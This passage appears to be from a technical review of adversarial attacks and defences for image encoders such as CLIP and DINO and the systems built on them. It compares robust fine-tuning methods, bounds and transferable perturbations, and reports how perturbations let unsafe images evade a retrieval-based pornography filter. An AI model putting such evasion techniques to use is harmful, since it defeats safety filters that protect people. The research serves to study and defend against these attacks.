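Malik and colleagues also applied adversarial instruction tuning to LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder. The clean captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and clean question-answering accuracy fell from 54.6% to 36.6%. Under APGD-Ensemble, both scores were practically zero. Attacking the images in both training stages raised the clean scores slightly, to 60.8 and 38.6%, but the model still had no resistance to attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues reported a similar result in 2025, when adversarial tuning on ordinary CLIP produced what they call "a completely crashed model".

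Malik and colleagues think that CLIP's features are too fragile and that adversarial tuning then disrupts the link between image and language. This may happen because training gives the language model conflicting targets. Suppose an attack gives a photograph of a dog the embedding of a kitchen. Training then rewards the language model for answering "dog" when that embedding comes from the attacked photograph and "kitchen" when it comes from a clean photograph of a kitchen. The model cannot satisfy both, but it can lower its loss by relying less on the image and guessing from the question. That would explain why performance on clean images fell so far.

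From this result, they conclude that robust visual features are a "strict prerequisite" for adversarial tuning. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that one fairly short tuning procedure fails when it starts from an encoder with no robustness. It would be informative to test FARE⁴ as an intermediate case, and to test a budget that starts near zero and grows during training. If either worked, a developer might get some of the benefit without web-scale pretraining.

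The other failure came from training the robust encoder along with the rest of the model. When Malik and colleagues let AdvXLCLIP-L change during adversarial instruction tuning, the captioning score under APGD-Ensemble fell from 43.5 to 35.1, although clean performance rose slightly. LLaVA scored 41.6 with ordinary tuning and a frozen encoder, so this form of adversarial training left the model less robust than ordinary tuning did. They conclude that tuning must preserve what the encoder learned in pretraining. Instruction tuning uses far fewer images than web-scale pretraining, and training against a three-step attack may be too weak to keep the encoder resistant to a much longer one.

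Wang, Xie and colleagues let ΔCLIP change during adversarial tuning, at a twentieth of the learning rate for the other parts, and robustness improved. The low rate may have protected the encoder. They did not compare this with a frozen encoder, which might have done even better. A developer can safely follow the advice to freeze the encoder, but the experiments do not show that every update to it is harmful.

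### What the experiments cannot separate

Malik and colleagues attribute the success of AdvXLCLIP to adversarial pretraining on images with text, and argue that scale without text is not enough. Their evidence that scale is not enough is the ViT-B/16, which was trained without text but also on a small scale, using ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images. To test the claim, they would need an encoder trained adversarially on a web-scale collection with class labels or no text at all.

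AdvXLCLIP-L's lead over FARE⁴ is as hard to explain as AdvXL's, because AdvXLCLIP-L also had both extra training and the freedom to move the embedding. Learning from captions may also contribute. The comparison between AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H comes closest to isolating one factor, since Malik and colleagues describe AdvXLCLIP-H as AdvXL-H without the final ImageNet stage. Under APGD-Ensemble, AdvXLCLIP-H has an average captioning score of 44.2, compared with 32.9 for AdvXL-H.

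ΔCLIP combines new data, synthetic captions, a captioning loss, a larger network and a final training phase at 8/255, so its results cannot show how much each one contributes. Training the same network on the same number of attacked images, with and without captions, would show how much the text contributes. Repeating this with 1 million and 1 billion images would show the effect of scale. Developers have good reason to choose one of these encoders, but they cannot know which parts of the recipe are necessary until someone runs such experiments.

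### Compute, model sizes and use

Training the encoder is the expensive part, and for ΔCLIP it took about four days on a TPU v4-512, a large cluster of Google's AI processors. Research credits from Google and Amazon covered part of the computing for Wang, Xie and colleagues, who work at a university and a US national laboratory. Most developers who download CLIP cannot afford a run of this kind, though well-funded laboratories can.

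Those developers can instead download a robust encoder, since Malik and colleagues say all the ones they used are publicly available. They would still have to train the connector and the language model. Wang, Xie and colleagues did this with adversarial tuning at 8/255 on 32 NVIDIA A5000 graphics processors in about a day and a half, or roughly 1,150 processor-hours. That is affordable for a small company with a model like LLaVA. A company with a much larger model would have to repeat far more training and recheck the model's performance on everything its customers use it for.

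Malik and colleagues tested the method with encoders ranging from ViT-L to the much larger ViT-G, but every language model whose size they state has 7 billion parameters. Larger language models may gain either more or less from a robust encoder, and adversarial tuning would take more compute because every attack step passes through the whole model.

The models in these studies are research systems, and the studies name no large production model that uses a web-scale robust encoder. A company could still have adopted one without announcing it.

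## Does robustness measured at the encoder carry over to every task?

Many systems built on a shared encoder contain no language model. They outline objects, estimate distances or search for similar images, and each has its own network, called a head, that turns embeddings into answers. Someone who hardens a public encoder cannot test it with every head that other developers will attach. A single measurement on the encoder alone would therefore be useful if it could predict how well all these systems resist attack.

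Robustness measured at the encoder can be proved to carry over to the simplest task heads if attacks hardly move the embedding, but this guarantee seldom applies in practice. In a 2024 experiment, a hardened encoder did well against attacks on its embedding, but classification, segmentation and depth estimation built on it were still almost defenceless against attackers who knew the task head.

### The adversarial sensitivity score

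*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) analyses systems whose head is a single matrix $W$. Such a linear head gives each class $j$ a score, or logit, $f(x)_j = W_j \cdot g(x)$, where $W_j$ is row $j$ of $W$ and $g(x)$ is the embedding. The system predicts the class with the highest logit. Developers often use linear heads because they are quick to train and leave the encoder unchanged.

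The adversarial sensitivity score is the average distance that the worst perturbation within the budget can move an embedding:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

Computing it takes a set of images but no labels and no head, so a developer can measure it before deciding what to build.

The first theorem limits how much an attack can raise the average loss. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss on clean images and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ the loss under the worst attack. With a probability of at least $1-\rho$,

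$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} - \mathcal{L} \;\le\; C_1\, L(W)\, S \;+\; C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

Here $L(W)$ measures the size of the head's weights, $C_1$ is the most the loss can rise per unit change in the logits, and $C_2$ is the largest possible loss. For the usual classification loss, $C_1$ is 2 and $L(W)$ is the length of the longest row of $W$. The last term accounts for sampling error in $S$, and is only 1.4% of $C_2$ with 10,000 images and 95% confidence. The movement of the embedding multiplied by the size of the weights therefore bounds the rise in loss.

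The second theorem concerns a single image. Let $y$ be the class predicted for the clean image, $\Delta_j$ the amount by which its logit exceeds that of a rival class $j$, and $w_j$ the length of the difference between the two classes' rows of weights. If $r$ is the furthest that any perturbation within the budget can move the embedding, the prediction cannot change as long as

$$r \;\le\; \min_{j\neq y}\frac{\Delta_j}{w_j}$$

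The right-hand side is the normalised margin. Suppose the winning class's logit is 2 higher than a rival's, and the difference between their weight rows has length 4. Moving the embedding a distance d changes this lead by at most 4d, so the rival cannot overtake the winner if d is less than 2/4 = 0.5. Another rival may trail by 3 but have a weight difference of length 10. For that rival the limit is only 3/10 = 0.3, so it is the greater threat even though its logit is lower.

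Both proofs use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. FARE's bound on cosines uses similar reasoning, but Nern and colleagues' theorems apply to heads trained for a new task, regardless of how the encoder was trained.

### How loose the bounds are

Nern and colleagues tested the theorems on two adversarially trained image classifiers, replacing the last layer of each with a new linear head. One was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, and attacked at 8/255. With a head for CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, the sensitivity score was 0.98 and the longest row of weights had length 4.4. The bound therefore allowed the loss to rise by up to 2 × 4.4 × 0.98 ≈ 8.6, enough to make the correct class more than 5,000 times less probable, but the measured rise was 0.74. Across six combinations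 of encoder and task, the bound was 12 to 55 times as large as the measured rise.

The condition for single images is also strict. On CIFAR-10, 42.2% of test images kept their correct label under attack, but only 13.4% met the condition. All images that met it withstood the attack, though this was not guaranteed, because Nern and colleagues estimated the movement with a 20-step PGD attack, which may miss the largest possible movement.

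The bounds are loose because they assume that the embedding moves in the worst direction. The lead changes by the full product of the two lengths only if the embedding moves exactly along the difference between the two rows of weights. Most movements are not fully aligned with that difference, so they change the lead less.

Nern and colleagues also suggest keeping the head's weights small, since the bound on the loss grows with them. In their test on CIFAR-10, this cut the length of the longest row of weights from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss from 0.74 to 0.46. But a smaller rise in loss does not necessarily mean fewer wrong answers. Halving every weight halves both the top class's lead over another class and the difference between their weights, so the normalised margin and every prediction stay the same.

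### One encoder, different images

The sensitivity score is more useful as a warning than as a guarantee. Nern and colleagues tested their other encoder, which had been adversarially trained on ImageNet, at 1/255. Its score was 1.27 on ImageNet photographs and 2.75 on photographs of landscapes and buildings, where a linear head kept 85.3% accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 images, enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels a side, the score was 15.7 and accuracy fell from 92% to 16%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, the score was 53.2 and accuracy fell from 87% to zero.

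The encoder and the type of head were the same each time, so robustness on the training images did not carry over to very different images. A developer could have seen the problem in the scores before training any head.

The score gives only a rough ranking, though. When Nern and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 128 pixels instead of 256, the score fell only from 15.7 to 12.7, but accuracy under attack rose from 16% to 57%.

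### When a head inherits robustness

If the new task uses images like those the encoder was trained on, a head trained on clean images can inherit much of the encoder's robustness. Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, replaced the last layer with one trained on clean images, and attacked the result with PGD at 8/255. After adversarial training with labels, the network with the new head had 84.7% accuracy on clean images and 42.9% under attack, while the original network had 49.5% under attack. After adversarial contrastive training, which uses no class labels, accuracy with the new head was 83.1% on clean images and 39.3% under attack.

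Adversarially training only the linear head on top of an ordinary encoder worked badly. Accuracy was 47.7% on clean images and 10.9% under attack. A linear head cannot restore information that the attack has already removed from the embedding.

Xing and colleagues explain this inheritance of robustness through feature purification. In ordinary training, one unit of the network may respond to several features, such as fur, wheels and sky. An attacker can then exploit a unit activated by fur to make the network register wheels that are not in the picture. Adversarial training favours units that respond to one feature each, which limits the attacker to the features actually present. Xing and colleagues prove this for two-layer networks on artificial data, so the mechanism is plausible but unproven for large vision transformers.

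In these experiments, the encoder and the head used the same collection of images. A public encoder has to work with other images and tasks.

### DeACL and the DINO encoders

DINO is a family of image encoders trained without captions or labels, mainly to produce matching outputs for different views of the same picture. Its second version, DINOv2, is often used for segmentation and depth estimation. TeCoA cannot harden these encoders because they have no matching text encoder, but a method that compares only image embeddings can harden them.

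*Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces DeACL, a method designed to reduce the time needed for robust training without labels. Earlier methods learned the embedding and its robustness at the same time. If learning without labels takes $M$ times as long as ordinary training and adversarial training takes $N$ times as long, doing both together takes about $M \times N$ times as long. DeACL does one after the other, which takes about $M + N$ times as long.

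It begins with a finished encoder $g$, which stays frozen, and trains a copy $g'$ with the loss

$$L_{\text{DeACL}} = d\big(g'(x), g(x)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(g'(x'), g'(x)\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance based on cosine similarity and $\lambda = 2$. The first term keeps the new embedding of a clean image close to the old one, and the other term keeps the attacked embedding close to the clean one. Zhang and colleagues also tried a single term like FARE's, with cosine similarity as the measure, and found that it worked less well.

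On CIFAR-10, a DeACL encoder with a linear head reached 80.2% accuracy on clean images and 45.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks on the classifier's decision, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues used the same dataset and perturbation budget for training and testing, as Xing and colleagues did for their encoder.

### The 2024 test on three tasks

In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) tested whether DeACL's robustness carries over to different tasks. They fine-tuned a DINO ViT-B/16 with DeACL on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 4/255, froze it, and trained linear heads for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. They then attacked each system at 8/255 with 20 steps of PGD.

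The encoder-level attack pushed the embedding as far as possible from its clean position. It targeted the class token for classification and the patch embeddings for segmentation and depth estimation, so it always disturbed an embedding the head used. The task-level attacks followed the gradient of the head's loss. For segmentation, Kowalczuk and colleagues used SegPGD, which first concentrates on pixels the system still labels correctly. For depth, they used DepthPGD, which increases the error in the estimated distances.

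The table compares the original DINO with the DeACL version. Accuracy and overlap range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Depth is measured by error, so lower is better.

| Task and images | Original, clean | Original, encoder-level | Original, task-level | DeACL, clean | DeACL, encoder-level | DeACL, task-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
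| Classification, CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Classification, STL10 (accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Segmentation, ADE20k (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes (overlap) | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC (overlap) | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
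| Depth, NYU-Depth v2 (error) | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

DeACL protected against encoder-level attacks better than against task-level attacks, in which the attacker knows the task head. On CIFAR-10, the DeACL system kept 0.73 accuracy under the encoder-level attack, compared with 0.01 for the original system, but fell to 0.02 under the task-level attack. In segmentation on ADE20k, its overlap was 0.14 under the encoder-level attack and 0.01 under the task-level attack. In depth estimation, DeACL cut the rise in error from 0.67 to 0.24 under the encoder-level attack, but only from 1.18 to 1.03 under the task-level attack.

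The defence also reduced performance on clean images, more in segmentation than in most of the classification tests. The overlap on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, fell by a fifth, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 3%. A developer who needs segmentation therefore takes the larger loss and gains no protection against an attacker who has the complete system.

STL10 is a partial exception, with an accuracy of 0.23 under the task-level attack, compared with about 0.10 for guessing. Its images come from ImageNet, which Kowalczuk and colleagues used for the fine-tuning, and they conclude that DeACL works only when the training and test images are similar. Nern and colleagues' sensitivity scores support this for CIFAR-10, because their ImageNet encoder was far more sensitive on enlarged CIFAR-10 images than on ordinary photographs. But segmentation also failed on PASCAL VOC, which consists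 of ordinary photographs.

The test was also harder than DeACL's own, because the attack budget was 8/255, twice the training budget. The larger budget may explain why the task-level scores are close to zero, but it does not explain the gap between the two attacks, which had the same budget. LLaVA with FARE⁴, also trained at 4/255, did much worse at 8/255 than at 4/255. Without a test of DeACL at 4/255, it is unclear how much protection it gives within the budget it was designed for.

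The two papers also differ on which encoder the training attack is computed on. Zhang and colleagues use the encoder under training, while Kowalczuk and colleagues describe using the original encoder. If Kowalczuk and colleagues did use the original, their new encoder was never trained to resist attacks on its own weaknesses, and the experiment would be weak evidence about DeACL. The new encoder's good scores under the encoder-level attack suggest that it was trained to resist them, unless the encoder-level attack was also computed on the original encoder.

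### Why the theorems and the experiment agree

All of Kowalczuk and colleagues' heads are linear, so the theorems apply to them. Their results do not contradict the claim that a stable embedding protects every linear head, because the experiment never showed that the embedding was stable.

The theorems require a limit on how far any allowed perturbation can move an embedding. An encoder-level attack only searches for a large movement, so one may still exist even if the attack fails to find it in 20 steps. Kowalczuk and colleagues report how well the systems performed under this attack, but not how far the embeddings moved. Each successful task-level attack on the classifier proves that an embedding moved further than the image's normalised margin, because otherwise the second theorem would have ruled out the change of class.

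The direction of a movement also matters. Suppose the correct class leads by 2, as in the earlier example, and the difference between the two rows of weights is (4, 0). If an attack moves the embedding by (0, 3), the lead changes by 4 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0 and the answer stays correct. If it moves the embedding by (−0.6, 0), the lead changes by −2.4 and the answer becomes wrong. The encoder-level attack selects the first movement because it is five times as long, whereas the task-level attack uses the weights to find the second.

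The effect is stronger in an embedding with many dimensions, such as the 768-dimensional vectors that a ViT-B/16 produces. Typically, only about 1/√768, or 1/28, of a random movement's length lies along any one chosen direction. A random movement of length 10 would shift the embedding by about 0.36 along the direction that matters in this example, which is less than the 0.5 needed to change the prediction. Real attacks do not move embeddings at random, but the calculation shows how a head's prediction can stay the same after a long movement yet change after a much shorter one.

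DeACL's use of cosine similarity may widen the gap further. Its loss does not depend on the length of an embedding, while the encoder-level attack in this test maximises straight-line distance. Such an attack can succeed just by stretching the embedding, which multiplies every logit of a linear head without a constant term by the same factor and leaves the predicted class unchanged. Kowalczuk and colleagues do not report embedding lengths, so it is unknown whether this happened.

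The same reasoning explains why Hu and colleagues found encoder-level and task-level attacks about equally strong on undefended segmentation systems. On an ordinary encoder, a perturbation can move the embedding so far that almost any head fails, even if the attacker didn't target it. Once a defence limits how far the embedding can move, the attacker needs to target a specific head, and can do so precisely only if they know that head.

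Depth estimation is especially vulnerable because it has no decision margin. A classifier gives the same answer until another class scores higher, but a linear depth head changes its estimate in proportion to any shift in the features along its weights. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025), which compares a task-agnostic attack with DepthPGD on DINOv2, points out that depth estimation must capture spatial relations among pixels instead of compressing the image into one vector. Even on the undefended DINOv2 ViT-S/14, Kowalczuk and colleagues' encoder-level attack raised the depth error only from 0.49 to 1.54, while DepthPGD raised it to 2.60.

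### Later attacks on undefended DINOv2

More recent work confirms that undefended encoders fail on many tasks. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) developed a general framework for attacks that disrupt the embedding as much as possible, and measured the damage to several downstream tasks. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that a plain PGD attack ruins the small DINOv2's results on every measure, although the model performs well under blurring, mirroring and JPEG compression. An encoder's stability under such everyday changes therefore does not show that it will withstand an attack.

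Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) report the clearest figures in *Dithering Defense*. They attacked DINOv2 ViT-S/14 for 50 steps with a perturbation budget of only 3/255. Classification accuracy on PASCAL VOC fell from 94.9% to zero, segmentation overlap fell from 79.3% to 10.5%, and depth error rose from 0.55 to 6.41. An encoder-level attack lowered the retrieval score, which measures how well the system finds other photographs of the same building, from 84.5% to 0.5%.

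These depth results cast doubt on the strength of the 2024 attack by Kowalczuk and colleagues. It used the same encoder, the same collection of indoor scenes and more than twice the budget, but raised the error only to 2.60. Belousov and colleagues took more steps and directly maximised the error they reported, while the 2024 attack used a training loss that also rewards smooth depth maps. The heads may also have differed. If the weaker attack explains the smaller error, DeACL's depth system would do even worse against a stronger one.

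Adversarial training can be used with frozen encoders. FARE fine-tunes the encoder before deployment, and developers can then keep the new encoder frozen in their systems. Belousov and colleagues clean the image instead because they consider adversarial training "fundamentally incompatible" with frozen encoders, which overstates the problem. The main limitation is that someone has to train the robust version and every system that uses the old one has to adopt it.

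### Robust encoders for judging similarity

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that robustness can carry over to a task without class names. They fine-tuned CLIP, DINO and DINOv2 encoders with FARE at 4/255, and also fine-tuned the CLIP encoders with TeCoA. In one of their tests, NIGHTS, the system has to choose which of two images people consider more similar to a reference image. It chooses by comparing cosine similarities and needs no trained head.

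The attacker altered the reference image by up to 4/255, using 100 steps of APGD on the loss of the final choice, so this was a task-level attack. Ordinary DINO fell from 90.2% on clean images to 1.1% under attack, while its FARE version fell from 90.9% to 72.2%. A convolutional CLIP encoder fell from 87.2% to zero, its FARE version from 90.6% to 74.3%, and its TeCoA version from 92.3% to 81.9%. Longer attacks made little difference, and a gradient-free attack found no further weaknesses.

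Unusually, the robust encoders also did better on clean images. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses faint patterns that people ignore, which brings the embedding closer to human judgement. Other tasks may depend on those patterns. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compares robust and ordinary CLIP in classification, segmentation and question answering on images that are naturally difficult rather than adversarially perturbed. The robust version does worse in most cases.

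The success on NIGHTS does not contradict the 2024 result. The attack budget matched the training budget, and FARE's objective protects the same vector that the system compares. There are also only two possible answers, so the attacker can succeed only by making the system prefer the other one, whereas a segmentation system chooses among many classes for each part of the image. The protection was much weaker on BAPPS, a similar test with distorted patches of 64 × 64 pixels. There, the attack cut the accuracy of the FARE version of DINO from 74.4% to 23.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it reversed most of the model's correct choices.

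Croce and colleagues also used image retrieval to filter pornography. Their system compares each new image with 1,500 labelled ones and copies the label of the nearest. The attacker, limited to perturbations of 8/255, tried to make unsafe images pass as safe by moving their embeddings towards those of 16 safe images. The attacker had access to the encoder but not to the 1,500 labelled images. The attack reduced the share of unsafe images caught from 91.6% to 4.2% with ordinary CLIP, from 92.2% to 75.0% with the FARE version of CLIP, and from 84.4% to 67.1% with the FARE version of DINO.

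An attacker who had the labelled images could do better, and another test by Croce and colleagues suggests how much this might matter. The LAION detector, a small trained classifier on top of ordinary CLIP, helped to filter a very large public collection of images. It caught 28.2% of unsafe images when the attacker knew only the encoder, and none when the attacker also knew the classifier. The 75.0% figure therefore applies to an attacker with partial knowledge, and they do not report the equivalent figure for an attacker who also has the labelled images.

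None of these later studies tests a hardened encoder against task-level attacks in segmentation, object detection, depth estimation or robot control. The 2024 result therefore still stands for segmentation and depth, but it comes from one encoder, one defence and one attack budget. A better test would need little computation, because Croce and colleagues have published their models. Researchers could attach linear segmentation and depth heads to the FARE versions of DINO and DINOv2 and attack the complete systems at 4/255.

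### Heads with more than one layer

Real systems often have heads that are more complex than linear ones. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a newer encoder in the DINO family, says that linear heads do not show everything an encoder can do as part of a larger system, so it adds much larger networks to the encoder for object detection, segmentation, depth estimation and three-dimensional reconstruction. Nern and colleagues state that their theorems do not cover nonlinear heads.

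A similar bound exists for any head whose output changes by at most $K$ times the change in its input, but for a deep network the provable value of $K$ can be too large to be useful. Suppose a language model has 32 layers and each could at most double a change in its input. The model's output could then change by up to $2^{32}$, or more than four billion, times the change in the embedding. The true effect would usually be far smaller, but this bound does not guarantee that.

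LLaVA also uses many vectors. If an attack moves each of its 576 patch embeddings by 0.5, the combined input moves by 0.5 × √576 = 12. Each patch may look stable even though the language model receives a large change overall. A sensitivity score measured on the class token would not cover the patch embeddings LLaVA uses.

The theorems apply to LLaVA in a limited sense. A language model's last layer is linear and gives a logit to every possible next word, so everything before that layer can count as $g$. But the score would then describe the whole system, including the question and the words already written, so a developer could not measure it by testing the encoder alone.

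A robust encoder can help protect a system with a complex head, even without a guarantee. The FARE encoder was trained only against encoder-level attacks, and LLaVA adds a nonlinear connector and a large language model, yet the combined system kept part of its captioning score under task-level attack. Only a task-level attack on the finished system can measure how much of the encoder's robustness carries over.

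### Developers who also change the encoder

Many developers fine-tune the encoder along with the head, which can destroy the encoder's robustness. Nern and colleagues retrained all the weights of their CIFAR-100 encoder on clean CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on clean images rose from 70.9% with the frozen encoder to 94.2%, but accuracy under attack fell from 42.2% to 3.9%. The sensitivity score rose from 0.98 to 8.93.

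With the ImageNet encoder, the same fine-tuning procedure had the opposite effect. Accuracy under attack rose from 15.8% to 38.4% on CIFAR-10 and from zero to 63.5% on Fashion-MNIST. The frozen encoder had been very sensitive to these images, and fine-tuning lowered its sensitivity score on Fashion-MNIST from 53.2 to 9.0.

Croce and colleagues found that limited fine-tuning can also help. They trained the FARE version of DINO on clean NIGHTS images with LoRA, and its accuracy under attack rose from 72.2% to 78.2%. They suggest that the task needs only a few features, which the encoder had already learned to compute robustly. But in the pornography filter, the same fine-tuning lowered the share of safe images that DINO recognised from 80.2% to 69.0%.

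Nern and colleagues found that an encoder's robustness score before fine-tuning did not predict how robust the fine-tuned system would be. A developer who changes the encoder's weights therefore has to test the finished system against attacks, even if the downloaded encoder did well in its own tests.

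## What can a developer do who inherits a vulnerable encoder?

A developer who downloads an encoder can rarely afford to repeat its pretraining but can choose how to adapt it. They can fine-tune the weights with or without attacked images, combine the encoder with others, or retrain it until it no longer matches an attacker's copy. Ordinary fine-tuning does not remove the vulnerability. Adversarial fine-tuning and extra encoders help against perturbations made on the public weights, but their designers tested them only against fairly weak attackers. Keeping a retrained encoder private also helps, though less against an attacker who works from a robust encoder or from several encoders.

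### Perturbations that survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes an encoder's weights, so a perturbation made on the public version might stop working on the fine-tuned one. *Pre-Trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) describes an attack designed to survive this change. The attacker downloads the public weights and looks for a perturbation that strongly raises the activations of the encoder's early layers. Fine-tuning tends to change those layers least, so the perturbation still works on a fine-tuned model the attacker has never seen. Ban and Dong tested the attack on ten downstream tasks without using any knowledge of them, and report a much higher success rate than earlier attacks.

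*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) introduced AdvEncoder, which trains a generator to produce a single perturbation that alters the fine texture of any image. The attack needs only the encoder and some unrelated pictures. The paper reports that its overall effect on six encoders was stronger than that of Ban and Dong's attack.

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, measured what AdvEncoder does to undefended classifiers built on ResNet18, a small convolutional network, pretrained in 11 different ways. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 10/255, average accuracy fell from 93.3% to 22.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.4% to 13.1% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each classifier apparently consisted of a frozen encoder and a small trained head, which is the easiest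 case for the attacker.

Other common ways of adapting an encoder do not help much either. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests several on GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs. Both attacks still changed the predicted class more than half the time on average after adversarial training of the head alone, and also after distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the old one. Pruning, which deletes the less important weights, weakened the attacks slightly once it had removed 60% of the weights, but by then accuracy on clean images had dropped by nearly 30%.

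Many developers now adapt large encoders by freezing the original weights and training small added modules. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024), which studies attacks transferred from public vision transformers to adapted classifiers, notes that this saves storage and performs about as well as full fine-tuning. However, the finished product then contains almost exactly the same encoder that the attacker has. It is less clear how much protection full fine-tuning gives, and *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) reports that there is still no comprehensive test across attacks and datasets.

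### Gen-AF and adversarial fine-tuning for one task

A developer can train the whole model on attacked images from the new task, but with few images this can ruin what the encoder learned in pretraining. Lei and colleagues report results for an encoder pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by matching different views of the same picture. On clean STL10 images, the classifier scored 66.1% with no defence, 22.2% after adversarial training with PGD, and 50.8% after TRADES, a variant meant to preserve clean accuracy.

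Zhou and colleagues designed Gen-AF to avoid this damage. It has two stages and produces a classifier for one task. In the first stage, the encoder and the head both learn from attacked images, but the encoder has a much lower learning rate. An extra term in the loss is meant to preserve the layout of the embeddings, that is, which images lie near which others:

$$L_{\text{gr}} = \sum_i\sum_j\left[W^c_{ij}\log\frac{W^c_{ij}}{W^a_{ij}} + (1-W^c_{ij})\log\frac{1-W^c_{ij}}{1-W^a_{ij}}\right]$$

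Here $W^c_{ij}$ is the share of image $i$'s similarity to the rest of the batch that belongs to image $j$, and $W^a_{ij}$ is the corresponding share for the attacked images. Suppose a clean photograph of a cat is equally similar to two other photographs, so both shares are 0.5. If the attack changes them to 0.25 and 0.75, each pair of images adds 0.14 to the loss. The loss is zero when the attacked images have the same shares as the clean ones.

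FARE ties each embedding to its original position, whereas this term only preserves relations between embeddings. The embeddings could all rotate together without raising the loss, and the new encoder would then not work with an existing connector or head. The term also compares clean and attacked images under the current weights, without using the original encoder. As with Sim-CLIP, the new encoder stays near the old one mainly because the learning rate is low.

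The second stage is meant to recover clean accuracy. Zhou and colleagues disturb the weights of one layer at a time and record how much the loss on attacked images rises. They then freeze the layers that matter most for robustness and train the rest on clean images.

Gen-AF was tested with ten pretraining methods, six datasets and five universal attacks. Averaged over the datasets, classifiers built on CIFAR-10 encoders kept between 65% and 87% accuracy under AdvEncoder, depending on the pretraining method. Accuracy was much lower in some individual tests. With an encoder pretrained using the NNCLR method, accuracy on ImageNet20, a 20-class selection from ImageNet, was 72.1% under AdvEncoder but 14.2% under Ban and Dong's attack.

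Some of Gen-AF's scores under attack are also much higher than ordinary classifiers' scores on clean images. With an encoder pretrained by MoCo v3, for example, the Gen-AF classifier scored 86.4% on attacked ImageNet20 images, while the ordinary classifier scored 59.5% on clean ones. The ordinary classifier was probably fitted much less thoroughly to the task. If so, part of Gen-AF's apparent benefit comes simply from adapting the encoder, and a fair comparison would need a baseline that fine-tunes the whole model on clean images.

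### Did Gen-AF lower clean accuracy?

Lei and colleagues argue that Gen-AF is impractical because it raises robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowers clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. The two clean figures seem to come from different encoders. Zhou and colleagues report 81.99% as the clean accuracy on STL10 of a SimCLR encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10. The 68.69% and 62.28% appear in Lei and colleagues' own comparison, which uses a SimCLR encoder pretrained on ImageNet.

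For the ImageNet encoder without Gen-AF, Zhou and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 62.81%, and Lei and colleagues report 66.14%. Gen-AF raised clean accuracy by 5.9 points over the first baseline and 2.6 over the second. Lei and colleagues also report in their tables that the undefended classifier's accuracy under AdvEncoder was 46.23%, so the corresponding gain in robustness is about 16 points, not the 27 they quote. Gen-AF may well reduce clean accuracy in other settings, but this example is not evidence of that.

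### How ZePAD combines three encoders

Gen-AF has to be repeated for every new task. Lei and colleagues wanted a defence that a developer could train once and use for many tasks without losing clean accuracy. A perturbation made for one encoder often fails on another that was trained differently, and their method, ZePAD, relies on this.

The developer starts with two public encoders pretrained by different methods, usually the one that needs protection and a second called BYOL. They train both on attacked images, using a loss that is the classification error plus 20 times a layout term almost identical to Gen-AF's. They train a third encoder with SimCLR, only on clean local images. They then freeze all three encoders and train a separate small classification head for each.

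When an image arrives, all three classifiers process it. If $m_i$ is the highest probability that classifier $i$ gives to any class, its confidence and its share of the decision are

$$c_i = m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{c_i}{c_1+c_2+c_3}$$

The final answer is the class with the highest weighted average probability. Suppose that, for an attacked photograph of a cat, the robust classifiers give "cat" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, while the local one gives "truck" a probability of 0.5. The confidences are 1.97, 1.28 and 0.50, which give weights of 0.53, 0.34 and 0.13. The weighted average for "cat" is then at least 0.66, well above any other class.

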